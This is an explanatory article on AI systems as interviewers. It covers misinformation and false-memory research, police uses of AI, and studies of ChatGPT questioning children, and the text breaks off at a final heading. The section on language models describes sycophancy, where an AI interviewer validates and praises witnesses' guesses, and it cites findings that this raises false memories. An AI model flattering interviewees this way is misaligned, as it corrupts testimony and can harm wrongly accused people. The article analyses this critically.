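# AI systems as interviewers and interrogators, and how they can shape human testimony

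## How questioning changes what people remember and say

An AI interviewer is software that questions people by text or voice. Simple systems present a fixed list of questions. Most recent ones use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose or word the next question based on the last answer. Employers use AI interviewers to screen job applicants, and social scientists use them to run research interviews. Psychologists have also begun to try them for taking the short first account that police want from witnesses soon after an event.

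Testimony, in the broad sense, is whatever a person reports under questioning, in court or elsewhere, about an event, themselves or their opinions. It depends on the questions as well as the person. William Stern, Guy Whipple and Hugo Münsterberg were writing about this in the early 1900s. Most of what psychologists have learned since concerns the mind of the person answering, so it applies to questioning by software as much as to questioning by a detective.

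### Memory as reconstruction

Remembering is partly reconstruction, in which people combine stored traces of an event with inferences and expectations. This view, described in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016), has replaced the common picture of memory as a recording that fades but does not otherwise change. Someone who recalls last month's car accident pieces it together from fragments of what they saw, what they know about accidents in general, and what they have heard or thought since, and the result is usually good enough.

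When people recall a detail, they do not automatically know where it came from. They have to work out whether they saw it, heard about it or imagined it, a judgement that psychologists call source monitoring. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, list several clues people use, including how much sensory detail the recollection has, how plausible it is, and whether they can recall having made it up. A vivid, plausible detail from another source can pass all of these checks.

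The misinformation effect is a change in a person's report of an event after they encounter false information about it. In the usual experiment, a person watches an event, such as a car at a stop sign. Later, a question, another witness or a news item mentions a yield sign. Later still, the researcher asks what sign stood at the corner, and the person reports a yield sign. A comparison group watches the same event but never encounters the false detail, so the difference in errors between the groups measures the effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) counts many hundreds of studies that use this design.

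Their review also covers what makes the effect larger or smaller. False information misleads people more after a long delay, when their memory of the event has weakened and the mismatch is harder to spot. Repetition also strengthens the effect. Mitchell and Zaragoza (1996) showed people a film of a burglary and suggested false details either once or three times, and three exposures misled more people. A warning before the misinformation helps, at least in the short term. In a 2014 meta-analysis, warnings given afterwards cut the effect by nearly half on average, but results in individual studies ranged from no benefit to complete removal of the effect.

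### The car-crash experiments

Psychologists call a question suggestive if it implies an answer or assumes a detail that the person has not mentioned. Such a question can convey false information without stating it. In the best-known demonstration, researchers changed a single verb in a question.

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of what they had seen and then answered specific questions. Nine students were asked, "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" The other four groups of nine got the same question with "hit" replaced by "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed into", 39.3 for "collided with", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

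The real speed influenced the students' estimates much less than the verb in the question did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students estimated a 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1 mph. They were close to guessing, and they used the verb as a cue.

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student wavering between 30 and 40 might pick the higher number on hearing "smashed", even though their memory hadn't changed. Or the verb might alter the memory, so that the student recalls a worse accident. In that case, students should also "remember" other things that go with a worse accident.

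To test this, they showed 150 students a new film of a four-second multiple-car crash. They asked fifty students the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question, and fifty no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but sixteen of the "smashed" students said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" students and six of those who had not been asked about speed.

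Loftus and Palmer then checked whether the verb affected reports of glass only by raising the speed estimate, and found that it did not. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported seeing glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. The researchers concluded that people merge what they saw with what they learn afterwards, until they can no longer tell the two apart.

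The evidence that memory changed is only suggestive. A student who recalled only that there had been a "smash" could have inferred that glass broke and ticked yes. Of the 50 students whose question used "smashed", 34 correctly said they had seen no broken glass. But the experiment showed that changing one word in a question affected answers to a different question a week later.

### Complying, guessing and remembering

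If a person answers "Yes, there was broken glass", the transcript doesn't show why they said it. They may be complying, which means going along with the interviewer without believing what they say. They may never have noticed whether there was glass, and be guessing. Or they may have internalised the interviewer's suggestion and now believe or remember that glass was there. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) describe the same problem with a witness who saw a hammer and later reports a screwdriver. He might never have noticed the tool, might trust what someone told him over his own memory, or might no longer remember the hammer at all.

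Someone who gave an answer only because they felt pressured may take it back once the pressure is off. Someone who guessed might have said "I don't know" if the interviewer had made that easy. A person with a false memory, a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently, will repeat it sincerely to the next interviewer and under oath.

Researchers can account for guessing with a comparison group. The six students who reported glass without being asked about speed show roughly how many people say yes regardless, so only the excess over that number can be attributed to the verb. Researchers need to ask more questions to separate compliance, belief and memory.

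Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, recruited 123 adults in Ireland. Each had an older relative who described true events from the participant's childhood and was confident that the participant had never got lost in a shopping centre. The researchers turned away another 63 people whose relatives thought it might have happened. Each participant read four childhood stories, supposedly all from the relative. In the third, which was invented, the participant got lost in a named local shop at about age five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly woman. Two video interviews followed, one to two weeks apart. The interviewers were friendly and persistent, using prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you."

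At the end of the second interview, before revealing the trick, the interviewer asked participants whether they remembered each event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. Pairs of trained coders also read the transcripts and judged whether each participant was describing a memory. The coders found a false memory in 35% of participants. Only 14% of participants said they remembered the event, while another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

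Finally, the interviewer said that one story was false and asked which. Participants no longer had any reason to play along, and 85% picked the shopping story. The test is imperfect because many of the true events were familiar family stories, so a participant could identify the false one by elimination. The earlier question is imperfect too, because, as Scoboria and colleagues point out, people may say "I remember" just to go along with the procedure, much as a suspect may say "I confess". But by comparing the answers, a researcher can see that most of the people who accepted the story had not come to remember it.

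### How often an interview can implant a whole event

Murphy and colleagues repeated one of the most cited experiments in psychology, the "Lost in the Mall" study that Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell ran in 1995. At the time, many memory researchers feared that some psychotherapists were unwittingly planting memories of childhood abuse in their patients. Six of the study's 24 participants, or 25%, came to report the false event in whole or in part. Loftus and Pickrell called this an existence proof and said it could not show what share of people would respond the same way.

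The Irish replication, with five times as many people, found false memories in 35% of participants. Of these, 33 recalled part of the false event and 10 recalled it substantially. Coders found false memories in 15% of the written responses, 19% of the first interviews and 35% of the second, whereas the rate had stayed flat in the 1995 study. Murphy and colleagues suspect the increase came from their own interviewers, whom they had trained to encourage participants to imagine and speculate when they could not recall. Reports of true events also rose over the same period, from 75% to 87%, so an interviewer who looked only at how much detail participants gave would have thought the method was working.

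Observers did not reliably spot the false memories. Murphy's team gave extracts from the second interviews to 1,006 Irish adults acting as mock jurors, without warning them that some memories might be false. The jurors judged that the speaker was describing a memory in 39% of the false-event extracts. This was higher than the coders' rate and far higher than the participants' own.

Results vary a great deal between studies, partly because laboratories define false memory differently. Scoboria and colleagues therefore used a single scheme to code 423 reports from the transcripts of eight published studies. They counted a report as a false memory only if the participant accepted the suggested event, added details beyond the suggestion and described mental imagery. By that standard, 30.4% of participants had formed a false memory. Another 23% had accepted the event to some degree without remembering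 it. About a tenth described vivid images but denied having a memory, and 36% showed no sign of acceptance.

The pooled data also give some idea of which techniques matter. The rate was 37% when interviewers had participants imagine the event and 19% when they did not. It was about 40% when the false story contained personal details, such as a real teacher's name, and 24% when it did not. In studies that used both techniques and gave a story without a faked photograph, the rate was 46%. Because participants were not randomly assigned across the eight studies, these gaps may partly reflect other differences between the studies.

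### The dispute over beliefs and memories

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, two British psychologists, have argued for a decade that such figures are too high. Their 2016 review distinguishes between believing that an event happened, having some experience of recollecting it, and being confident that the recollection is real. They use "full memory" only for recollection held with confidence. Across the implantation studies, an average of 47% of participants had some experience of recollecting the event, however vague or speculative, but only about 15% had full memories. Brewin and Andrews think the true figure for full memories may be even lower, because participants tend to rate their memories as weaker than the researchers do.

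Everyday language makes it easy to confuse believing that something happened with remembering it. Brewin and Andrews cite a study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to remember footage of the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such footage existed. When the researchers questioned them more closely, 80% of those statements expressed a belief that they had seen the footage, without any recollection of seeing it.

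Murphy's team had published the transcripts of its Irish replication, so the two critics could test the point on someone else's data. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin broke the invented story into six core details, such as being about five, crying and meeting an older woman, and counted how many each participant explicitly recalled. People coded as having a false memory recalled an average of 1.47 of the six, according to *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025). A fifth of the supposed full memories did not include being lost. About half of the people coded as having a false memory also described similar events that may really have happened to them. One participant, quoted in the pair's 2025 Scientific American article *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, did not really remember the suggested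 event but said "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence." After excluding such cases, Andrews and Brewin counted 5 false memories, a rate of 4%, where Murphy's team had counted 43.

Defenders of the paradigm replied within months. In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Wade and colleagues object that the new criteria exclude the most ordinary kind of false memory. They argue that if memory is reconstructive, false memories should contain scraps of real experience, general knowledge and speculation, so finding these in a report does not make the report true. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), Murphy and Greene similarly argue that people build new memories by merging bits of old ones.

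Neither count is very reliable. Szojka and colleagues, who largely side with the critics, note that coders on both teams often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement fell as low as 0.60 for Murphy's team and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin. Szojka and colleagues also stress how much deception the method needs. The researcher makes up the whole story, says it came from a trusted relative, places it among true stories and asks about it repeatedly. Few job interviews or witness statements involve all this, so none of these percentages measure the chance that an ordinary interview will create a false memory. But Wade and colleagues point out that real cases can involve pressures that no ethics committee would allow in a laboratory.

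The dispute over whether people remember a false event or only believe it happened matters less for judging an interview than its intensity suggests. Nobody in the dispute denies that the Irish participants changed what they said about their own lives. 66% came to remember or believe an event that, as far as their relatives knew, had never happened. Belief may be enough to change what people do, and Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that recollection adds little further effect on behaviour once belief is strong. The distinction is still useful during questioning. An investigator can properly weigh a statement such as "I don't remember it, but my mother says it happened", but it will be recorded only if the interviewer asks how the person knows.

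### Who is more suggestible

Loftus and colleagues report that young children and older adults accept misinformation more readily than young adults do, probably because they have fewer mental resources for comparing a suggestion with what they saw. Ceci and Bruck's *Suggestibility of the child witness* (1993), the standard review on children, also records the contrary view that children are as reliable as adults about things done to their own bodies. Children seem somewhat less likely to accept implausible suggestions. In a 1999 study that Szojka and colleagues describe, most children aged 5 to 12 remembered neither of two false events, and those who did were far more likely to recall getting lost than receiving an enema. But with the help of a fake newspaper article, another team got 39% of children to supply details of their own abduction by a UFO.

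A witness's temporary state also affects memory, and the effect can depend on when that state occurs. People who had gone without sleep when they watched a crime formed more false memories after receiving misinformation, but people who lost sleep afterwards and recovered before receiving it did not show the same increase. Witnesses who were drunk during a staged theft were more suggestible a week later, when sober. Stress can have a similar effect. After military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation in training, misinformation led some of them to identify the wrong interrogator or report a weapon that had not been in the room.

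Among Chinese students, those with higher intelligence scores resisted misinformation better. This correlation is consistent with police rules in many countries that treat people with intellectual disabilities as vulnerable interviewees, but differences among students are weak evidence of how a person with a disability will respond. The evidence about isolation is also indirect, because the interrogation study examined stress, which often accompanies isolation in custody but is distinct from it.

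People cannot be reliably sorted into those who are suggestible and those who are safe. Even people with exceptionally accurate memories for their own lives accept misinformation as often as anyone else, and poor performance on one false-memory task is a weak predictor of performance on another. Loftus and colleagues apply these findings to the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a test that experts use in court. The examiner presents a short story, asks misleading questions about it, tells the person that they have made mistakes and sees whether the answers change. Loftus and colleagues warn that a high score may not mean the person was suggestible in the disputed interview.

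### What a language model does in an interview

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In an interview, its input is one long text containing the operator's instructions, any case notes the operator has added, and everything both sides have said so far. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until its turn is complete. The person's answer is then added to the text for the model's next turn.

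Such a system has no access to the event. It produces text that fits the conversation, and a false detail can fit as well as a true one. If a witness has described a man running out of a shop, a question about the bag he was carrying sounds natural whether or not he had a bag. Errors can also come from the case notes or from speech recognition mistakes, and the system words them as fluently and confidently as everything else. Because each new question draws on the whole conversation, an error that enters once can return in later questions. In the burglary experiment, this kind of repetition strengthened the effect of misinformation.

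Another weakness comes from a later stage of training, in which developers show people alternative responses, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. People tend to like responses that agree with them, so the model drifts towards sycophancy, agreeing with users and praising them more than accuracy warrants. A sycophantic interviewer may tell a witness who says the car was "maybe blue" that this is a very helpful detail, which gives the witness a reason to treat a guess as a memory. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI chatbots that questioned witnesses produced more false memories than conventional questioning did.

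An operator can write instructions against both tendencies, such as one that forbids the AI to introduce any detail the witness has not already mentioned. But these instructions are more input text for the model, so they make suggestive questions less likely without ruling them out.

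## Deciding which interviews an AI system may conduct

Instructions cannot fully prevent an AI interviewer from asking suggestive questions, so anyone planning an AI-led interview must first decide whether an AI should conduct it at all. Employers and social scientists already use AI interviewers at scale. Police forces have moved more slowly, and most of the AI they use for interviews processes what people told a human interviewer.

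An early precedent is iBorderCtrl, a border-control trial that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019. An animated guard questioned travellers by webcam while software scored their faces for signs of lying. Critics doubted that lying can be detected from a person's face, and the system never went into routine use.

### AI in police interviewing

*Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, by the forensic psychologists Milne and May (2026), describes three ways AI could help with interviews. A chatbot could take first accounts from large numbers of witnesses. Software could prompt a human interviewer to ask open questions in later interviews. Officers could also practise their technique on AI-driven avatars such as EchoMind and Innsikt.

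Milne and May present all of these as possibilities that need more research, and there is little sign of routine use. Researchers have tried out one chatbot for taking first accounts, ChatCharlie. A team at Washington State University has built an app that suggests follow-up questions to officers at domestic violence calls, but the team was still looking for police departments to test it, according to New Atlas's *AI legal agent designed to guide police during domestic violence calls*. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could take on in England and Wales within five years. One is writing questions for a witness or victim of a particular offence. The model does not conduct the interview itself in any of the tasks listed for the investigation stage.

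Police forces already use AI for interview paperwork. Katz (2026), a British minister writing to a fellow peer, put the saving from one transcription tool at 33,000 investigator hours. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* assesses Hertfordshire Constabulary's pilot of software that turns recorded interviews with domestic abuse victims into written statements. Despite its name, the Oslo police project in Politiet's *AI4Interviews* (2025) also concerns speech-to-text and automatic reports.

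Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, has recommended more of this kind of help. His review of the criminal courts in England and Wales came out in two parts, in July 2025 and February 2026, and most of its proposals on AI are in the second. The overview of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* proposes only tools to support police and prosecutors, not an AI interviewer, although Milne and May write that he wants AI in investigative interviewing too. The nearest recommendation in Szaniszlo's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* is for AI to help police draft witness statements. Leveson wants AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", but that principle does not settle who should ask the questions. A chatbot that takes a first account makes no formal decision, yet it can change the evidence that people later use to make one.

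The national policing AI centre, PoliceAI, opened on 10 June 2026. It has about 50 staff and £75 million of government money over three years to test AI tools and roll them out across all 43 forces in England and Wales. The NPCC's launch announcement, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), describes projects dealing with case files, images of child sexual abuse and CCTV, but none that involve questioning people.

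No public report in English appears to describe a police force letting an AI system question suspects in custody. A small trial, or one covered only by local media in another language, could have escaped notice. PoliceAI has promised a public register of the AI that forces use, with a first version due in autumn 2026. This should make such a trial in England or Wales harder to miss. KUAR reported in *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) that a company in the United States offers AI personas to police departments, but these are for use online, outside the interview room.

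### The case for an AI interviewer

The best argument for AI is that it could take people's accounts sooner. In September 2025 nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries the most serious crimes in England and Wales. That was more than twice the 2019 figure, and the worst-affected courts were setting trial dates as late as 2030. Witnesses who wait for years may forget important details, according to the review's plain-language summary, *The problems in criminal courts in England and Wales*.

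An AI interviewer could take a witness's account on the day of the event, before the witness has forgotten much, talked to other witnesses or read the news. It cannot shorten the wait for trial, but lawyers could compare the early account with what the witness says in court years later.

Availability matters for the same reason. After a fight outside a bar, two officers might interview three witnesses before the rest go home, whereas software could question all of them that night, each on their own phone. It could in principle do this in several languages, but machine translation is not yet dependable enough, at least on the figures in *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*. This critical commentary gives current tools an accuracy score of 80% for Spanish and 57% for Vietnamese.

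Another argument for AI interviewers is consistency. Human interviewers set a lower standard than many people assume. In 1992 John Baldwin studied more than 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales and found that officers routinely assumed they knew what had happened and sought confirmation of it. A national evaluation by Colin Clarke and Rebecca Milne still found serious deficits in 2001. Milne and May say that lack of training is only part of the reason. Officers are also short of time, and forces favour generalists over specialists, which more training will not fix. An AI interviewer with a fixed set of opening questions would ask every witness those questions in the same words, and a force could test the wording beforehand. It is fair to compare the AI with the officer who would otherwise conduct the interview, who may be a hurried generalist.

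### The case against

Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a fault in an AI interviewer can affect every interview in a force until somebody notices, whereas an officer's bad habit affects only that officer's interviews. Sycophancy may be a common fault of this kind. Milne and May report from their continuing research that people recall less accurately, and make more errors, after using sycophantic AI systems that validate and elaborate their accounts. Their article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the finding is consistent with what psychologists know about human interviewers who encourage guessing.

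The risk of contaminating a witness's memory weakens the argument for interviewing quickly. An early interview takes place when the witness's memory is at its best, but if the interviewer contaminates that memory, nobody can recover the original. A poor interview on the first evening could be worse than a good one a week later. Nobody yet knows how the risk differs for children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities, which Milne and May call a particularly urgent gap.

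Human review may not catch an AI system's errors. Investigators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, especially when the output is confident and well laid out. In the related field of report writing, *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes studies in which errors remained after officers had reviewed the text. Calder and colleagues give the example of a language model that adds content to a witness statement. The addition may make a weak case look strong enough to charge someone. In a strong case, it may discredit an honest witness if the defence discovers it.

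The promised time savings are also uncertain. Ministers expect AI to free about six million police hours a year by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026). But the studies that Fradella and White discuss found that AI report writing saved no time. The research project PROBabLE Futures described a police trial of automatic transcription in its *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025). Officers in the trial produced statements faster, but the errors and corrections left prosecutors with more material to review. These findings concern paperwork, so they are only indirect evidence about AI interviewers. A chatbot that conducts a whole interview would at least save the officer the time spent in the room, though someone would still have to check the result.

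### Four questions for sorting interviews

The arguments on both sides apply to some interviews much more than to others. Four questions help distinguish these cases: whether the person is reporting a memory, an opinion or a description of themselves; whether they can refuse or leave; what happens to them if the account is wrong; and whether the account can be checked against anything else. These questions are a rule of thumb and have not been tested experimentally.

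Memories need the most protection because questioning can damage them. Wording also sways opinions, but a researcher who discovers a loaded question can usually reword it and ask a new sample of people, while a witness can't be replaced. People describing themselves, such as job applicants, choose what to show, and the main danger is that the interviewer steers or misjudges them. Many interviews combine memories, opinions and self-descriptions. For example, an applicant who answers "Tell me about a difficult customer" is using a memory to describe themselves.

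The freedom to leave limits how much pressure an interviewer can apply, because a person who finds the questions confusing or insistent can stop instead of agreeing to things to get the interview over with. But people have little real choice if refusing the chatbot means waiting six weeks for an officer or dropping out of the running for a job. An organisation can give them a real choice by offering a human interviewer on similar terms.

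Errors can also hurt people who are not in the interview. If a witness wrongly names a neighbour, the neighbour may be arrested while the witness suffers nothing. Anyone deciding whether to use AI should therefore count the harm to others as well as to the interviewee.

A check on testimony counts only if it is independent of the interview. Asking the same witness again will not expose a false memory. Two witnesses who agree may not be independent if the same AI system questioned both. If the operator had put the first witness's account into the system's case notes, the system could reveal a detail from it in a question to the second witness. The two accounts would then match because one had influenced the other, as can happen when witnesses talk to each other.

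The answers should not be averaged, because a good answer to one question does not always offset a bad answer to another. For example, a pleasant interview style cannot make up for holding someone in a locked room, although good CCTV can make up for a witness's uncertain memory.

### Five cases

| Interviewee | What they report | Can they refuse or leave? | Harm if the account is wrong | Possible checks |
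|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting witness | A memory | Yes | Mostly to others: an innocent person faces a charge, or a thief escapes one | CCTV, till and stock records |
| Child in an abuse inquiry | A memory | Only with difficulty, as adults are in charge | Abuse continues, or an innocent adult loses their family or liberty | Often very few |
| Suspect in custody | A memory, a denial or a confession | They may be able to stay silent, but cannot leave | Wrongful conviction, or a guilty person goes free | Sometimes CCTV, phone or forensic evidence |
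| Call-centre applicant | A picture of themselves, with some memories | Yes, but it may cost them the job | They lose a job they could have done | Work tests, references |
| Survey respondent | Usually an opinion | Yes | Little to them, though the overall results may mislead | Comparison with other interviewers and wordings |

An AI system should not question a child in a real inquiry, because young children are especially suggestible and the accused is often the only other person who knows what happened. A child might well find a machine less frightening or embarrassing to talk to than a stranger. Researchers can test this with harmless staged events, where they know the truth. AI has a safer role in preparing for real inquiries, as an avatar with which interviewers can practise.

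The suspect in custody should also have a human interviewer, at least until there is much better evidence. Baldwin's findings are the strongest argument for using an AI instead, since officers who presume guilt are a real danger and software does not lose its temper. But an AI interviewer whose case notes contain the police theory may base its questions on that theory, and the suspect cannot leave. Recording the interview and prompting a human interviewer to ask open questions could offer some of the same benefits with less risk. The law also limits how anyone may question a suspect.

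The survey respondent is the easiest case. If the questions are about a topic such as public transport, the researcher can randomly assign some people to a human interviewer and compare the results. But a survey about crime may ask someone to describe an assault, and that person may later have to testify about it. For those questions, the researcher should treat the respondent as a witness.

An AI interview is defensible for the call-centre applicant if the employer takes certain precautions. It lets people apply outside working hours, and a spoken interview tests a skill the job requires. But an employer rarely learns about the good applicants it rejected, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. The employer should offer the option of a human interviewer, have a person make the decision, and give some applicants a work test regardless of their interview score to find out which ones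 the system misjudges.

The shoplifting witness is the hardest case to decide. Leveson expects shop theft to bring more cases into the courts, and a cashier who saw a stranger for ten seconds may wait days for an officer. If the cashier is an adult, is free to ask for an officer instead, and was working in view of a camera, an AI system could reasonably take the first account that afternoon. The force should keep the full recording of the interview and not give the system the case notes. If there is no footage and the case depends on whether the cashier can identify the thief, a trained officer should ask the questions. Even when an AI interview is reasonable, its benefit depends on the system asking what the cashier saw without suggesting any of the answer.

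## Wording the questions

An interviewer cannot take back a detail once a question has revealed it. A witness interview should therefore begin with the broadest question and narrow only where the answers leave gaps. In the first stage, free recall, the interviewer asks the person to tell everything they remember and then stays quiet. The interviewer next uses open prompts to ask for more about what the person has already mentioned, and then asks specific questions about who, what, when or where. Closed questions, which a person can answer with "yes", "no" or an item from a list, come last. The interviewer should never ask a suggestive question.

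If an interviewer asks about a knife at the start, nobody can later tell whether the witness would have mentioned one unprompted. Because of the misinformation effect, a witness who saw no knife may even come to report one. If the interviewer asks at the end, the record at least contains a full account that the witness gave before hearing the question.

Broad questions make people search their memory, whereas closed questions let them pick whatever sounds familiar. *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which recognition questions of this kind led children to guess more and say "I don't know" less.

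### One robbery question in seven forms

Suppose a customer who saw a robbery at a petrol station has so far said only that a man came in and shouted at the girl on the till. The interviewer wants to know whether the man was armed. The question types below largely follow the definitions in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025).

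| Type | What the interviewer does | Robbery version | Detail it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Asks for the whole account | "Tell me everything you remember, from the beginning." | None |
| Open prompt | Asks for more about something the witness mentioned | "You said a man shouted at the girl on the till. Tell me more about that." | None |
| Specific | Asks who, what, when or where | "What was the man doing with his hands?" | His hands matter |
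| Closed, yes or no | Offers one answer to accept or reject | "Did he have a knife?" | A knife |
| Closed, multiple choice | Offers a list | "Did he have a knife or a gun?" | A weapon, of one of two kinds |
| Suggestive, by assumption | Takes an unmentioned detail for granted | "How close did he hold the knife to her?" | A knife, held near her |
| Suggestive, by expectation | Implies the right answer | "He threatened her with a knife, didn't he?" | A knife, a threat and the answer "yes" |

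Small changes can move a question from one row to another. "What was he holding?" assumes that he was holding something, though it looks like a harmless specific question. "What colour was the handle of the knife?" is suggestive unless the witness has already mentioned a knife, so nobody can classify such a question without reading what came before it.

The most useful check is to look for details that the interviewer mentions before the witness does. "Did he have a knife?" fails this check even though it leaves the witness free to say no. Sometimes an investigator has to ask it anyway, for example when officers are about to approach the man. The record should then show who mentioned the knife first, and if the witness says yes, the interviewer should go back to an open prompt such as "Tell me about the knife."

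Most adults treat a polite question like "Could you tell me what he did?" as a request for an account, but young children often answer it literally and say "yes". In tests by Järvilehto and colleagues, instructions alone did not stop language models from using this form.

### The cognitive interview

Two procedures for asking questions in roughly this order have been tested more than any others. The American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the first, the cognitive interview, in the 1980s. Investigators use it mainly with witnesses and victims. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), the method draws on the theory that people retrieve memories through cues, so the interviewer helps the witness recreate the cues present at the time.

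The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the place and to what they were feeling, and then to report everything, including details that seem trivial. The witness may later go through the events in a different order or describe them from another position in the scene. *LAPIS* (2024), which presents a language-model system for police investigators, draws similar advice from a police textbook, that the officer should take the witness through the event step by step and pause for a few seconds between steps. In one of its worked examples, an officer considers collecting only the key details to close the case sooner, and the correct response rejects this because it invites bias.

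The main evidence on the cognitive interview comes from studies of mock events. In 2010 Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser pooled 25 years of research and found that it produced many more correct details than comparison interviews, with a small increase in errors. This is worthwhile when an investigator can check the extra details, but less so when a single wrong detail could send someone to prison.

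A cognitive interviewer asks witnesses to picture a scene they have already described. In the implantation studies, the interviewer described an event and asked the person to imagine it, and these imagination exercises were associated with higher rates of false memory. An AI interviewer that says "Picture the man with the knife" to someone who has mentioned only a man is using the second method, because it has added the knife.

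### The NICHD protocol for children

The other procedure is named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. Its interviews begin with an introduction that includes ground rules, followed by rapport-building, a practice narrative, questions about the suspected event, and a closing stage. One ground rule is that it is fine for the child to say "I don't know". In the practice narrative, the child describes something harmless, such as a recent birthday, at length.

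Children need this practice because adults often question them to test what they know. Lamb and Brown (2006), in *Conversational apprentices*, argue that this habit works badly in interviews. Children rely on adults to keep the conversation going and are eager to please, so they may include an adult's assumptions in their own accounts.

In a 2007 review of field studies, Michael Lamb and colleagues reported that interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones, as in comparable interviews without it. The interviews were part of real investigations, in which researchers seldom know what happened to the child, so the figures don't measure whether the answers were true. The case that the protocol makes answers more accurate rests largely on separate research into how children respond to each type of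 question.

Training alone doesn't keep interviewers to the protocol. Sun and colleagues describe research in which interviewers' questions improved greatly with regular feedback but got worse soon after it stopped. Even experienced interviewers turn to specific questions too early, and some regard leading questions as necessary in difficult cases. Because a program doesn't get tired or impatient, Sun and colleagues expected ChatGPT to follow the guidance better than untrained people would.

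### ChatGPT and 78 children

Researchers recruited 78 children aged 6 to 8 in 2023. Each child joined a video call and watched a film of 30 to 90 seconds in which a man and a child talked, took photographs and had some physical contact. The scenes were innocent, but similar behaviour could occur in an abuse case. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children, while a researcher typed in their answers and read each new question aloud. University students without interview training questioned the other 38. The students and the model received nearly identical instructions to ask one question at a time, always try to use open questions, and continue until they were satisfied that they knew what had happened.

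Neither the model nor the students asked many recommended questions. These made up 29% of the model's questions and 27% of the students', and the difference was not significant. The recommended category included specific questions such as "What did they photograph?", and only 1 of the model's 435 classified questions was fully open, compared with 27 of the students' 872. Closed questions made up 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students'.

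The model asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23. The students repeated themselves and went off topic more often, but they also followed up more on what the children said. The model tended to stop once a child had given it some information.

Children gave the model fewer false details overall, about two per interview compared with about three for the students. The rate per question did not differ significantly, so the model's advantage may come from having asked fewer questions. Children gave similar numbers of distinct correct details, 8.5 to the model and 7.5 to the students, or about a tenth of what the films contained. The model drew out about twice as many of these per question, but early questions usually bring out the most new material, so any interviewer who stops early will tend to score well on that measure.

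The study only partly supports the usual advice about question types. Recommended questions produced fuller answers than other questions did, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Across both groups, a recommended question drew out an average of 1.58 correct details and 0.18 incorrect ones, compared with 0.97 and 0.12 for other questions. That is about one error for every nine correct details with recommended questions and one for every eight with the others.

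Untrained students are a low standard to compare the model against. Sun and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that children often first disclose abuse to teachers and other adults without interview training, but a police force choosing an interviewer will want to know how the model compares with a specialist. Children were also assigned to interviewers less randomly than the researchers say, because a child got a human interviewer only when a student had booked the same time slot.

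The children heard a person speak the model's questions, and 22 of the 36 who gave a usable answer thought a person had also devised them. The experiment therefore tested only the model's wording, not a complete AI interviewer, which would also have to understand a six-year-old's speech and recognise when the child had finished. The relay may even have helped by slowing the interview. It left an average gap of 8.6 seconds before each new question, compared with 3.5 seconds for the students, and the researchers suggest that this gave children time to think.

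A follow-up, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), compared models with trained interviewers and had either a person or an avatar present the questions. The presenter made no significant difference, so the relay is less likely to explain the earlier results. The models again asked fewer questions than the interviewers, and a smaller share were open. Each of the models' questions brought out more correct details but also more errors about central details, which an investigation is most likely to depend on.

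The models did better at the warm-up. All the children got the same memory questions, but those who had first answered rapport-building questions written by a model talked more and later remembered more accurately than those whose warm-up was written by people. An operator could use a model for the warm-up and a fixed protocol for questions about the event itself.

### Writing one question and holding a conversation

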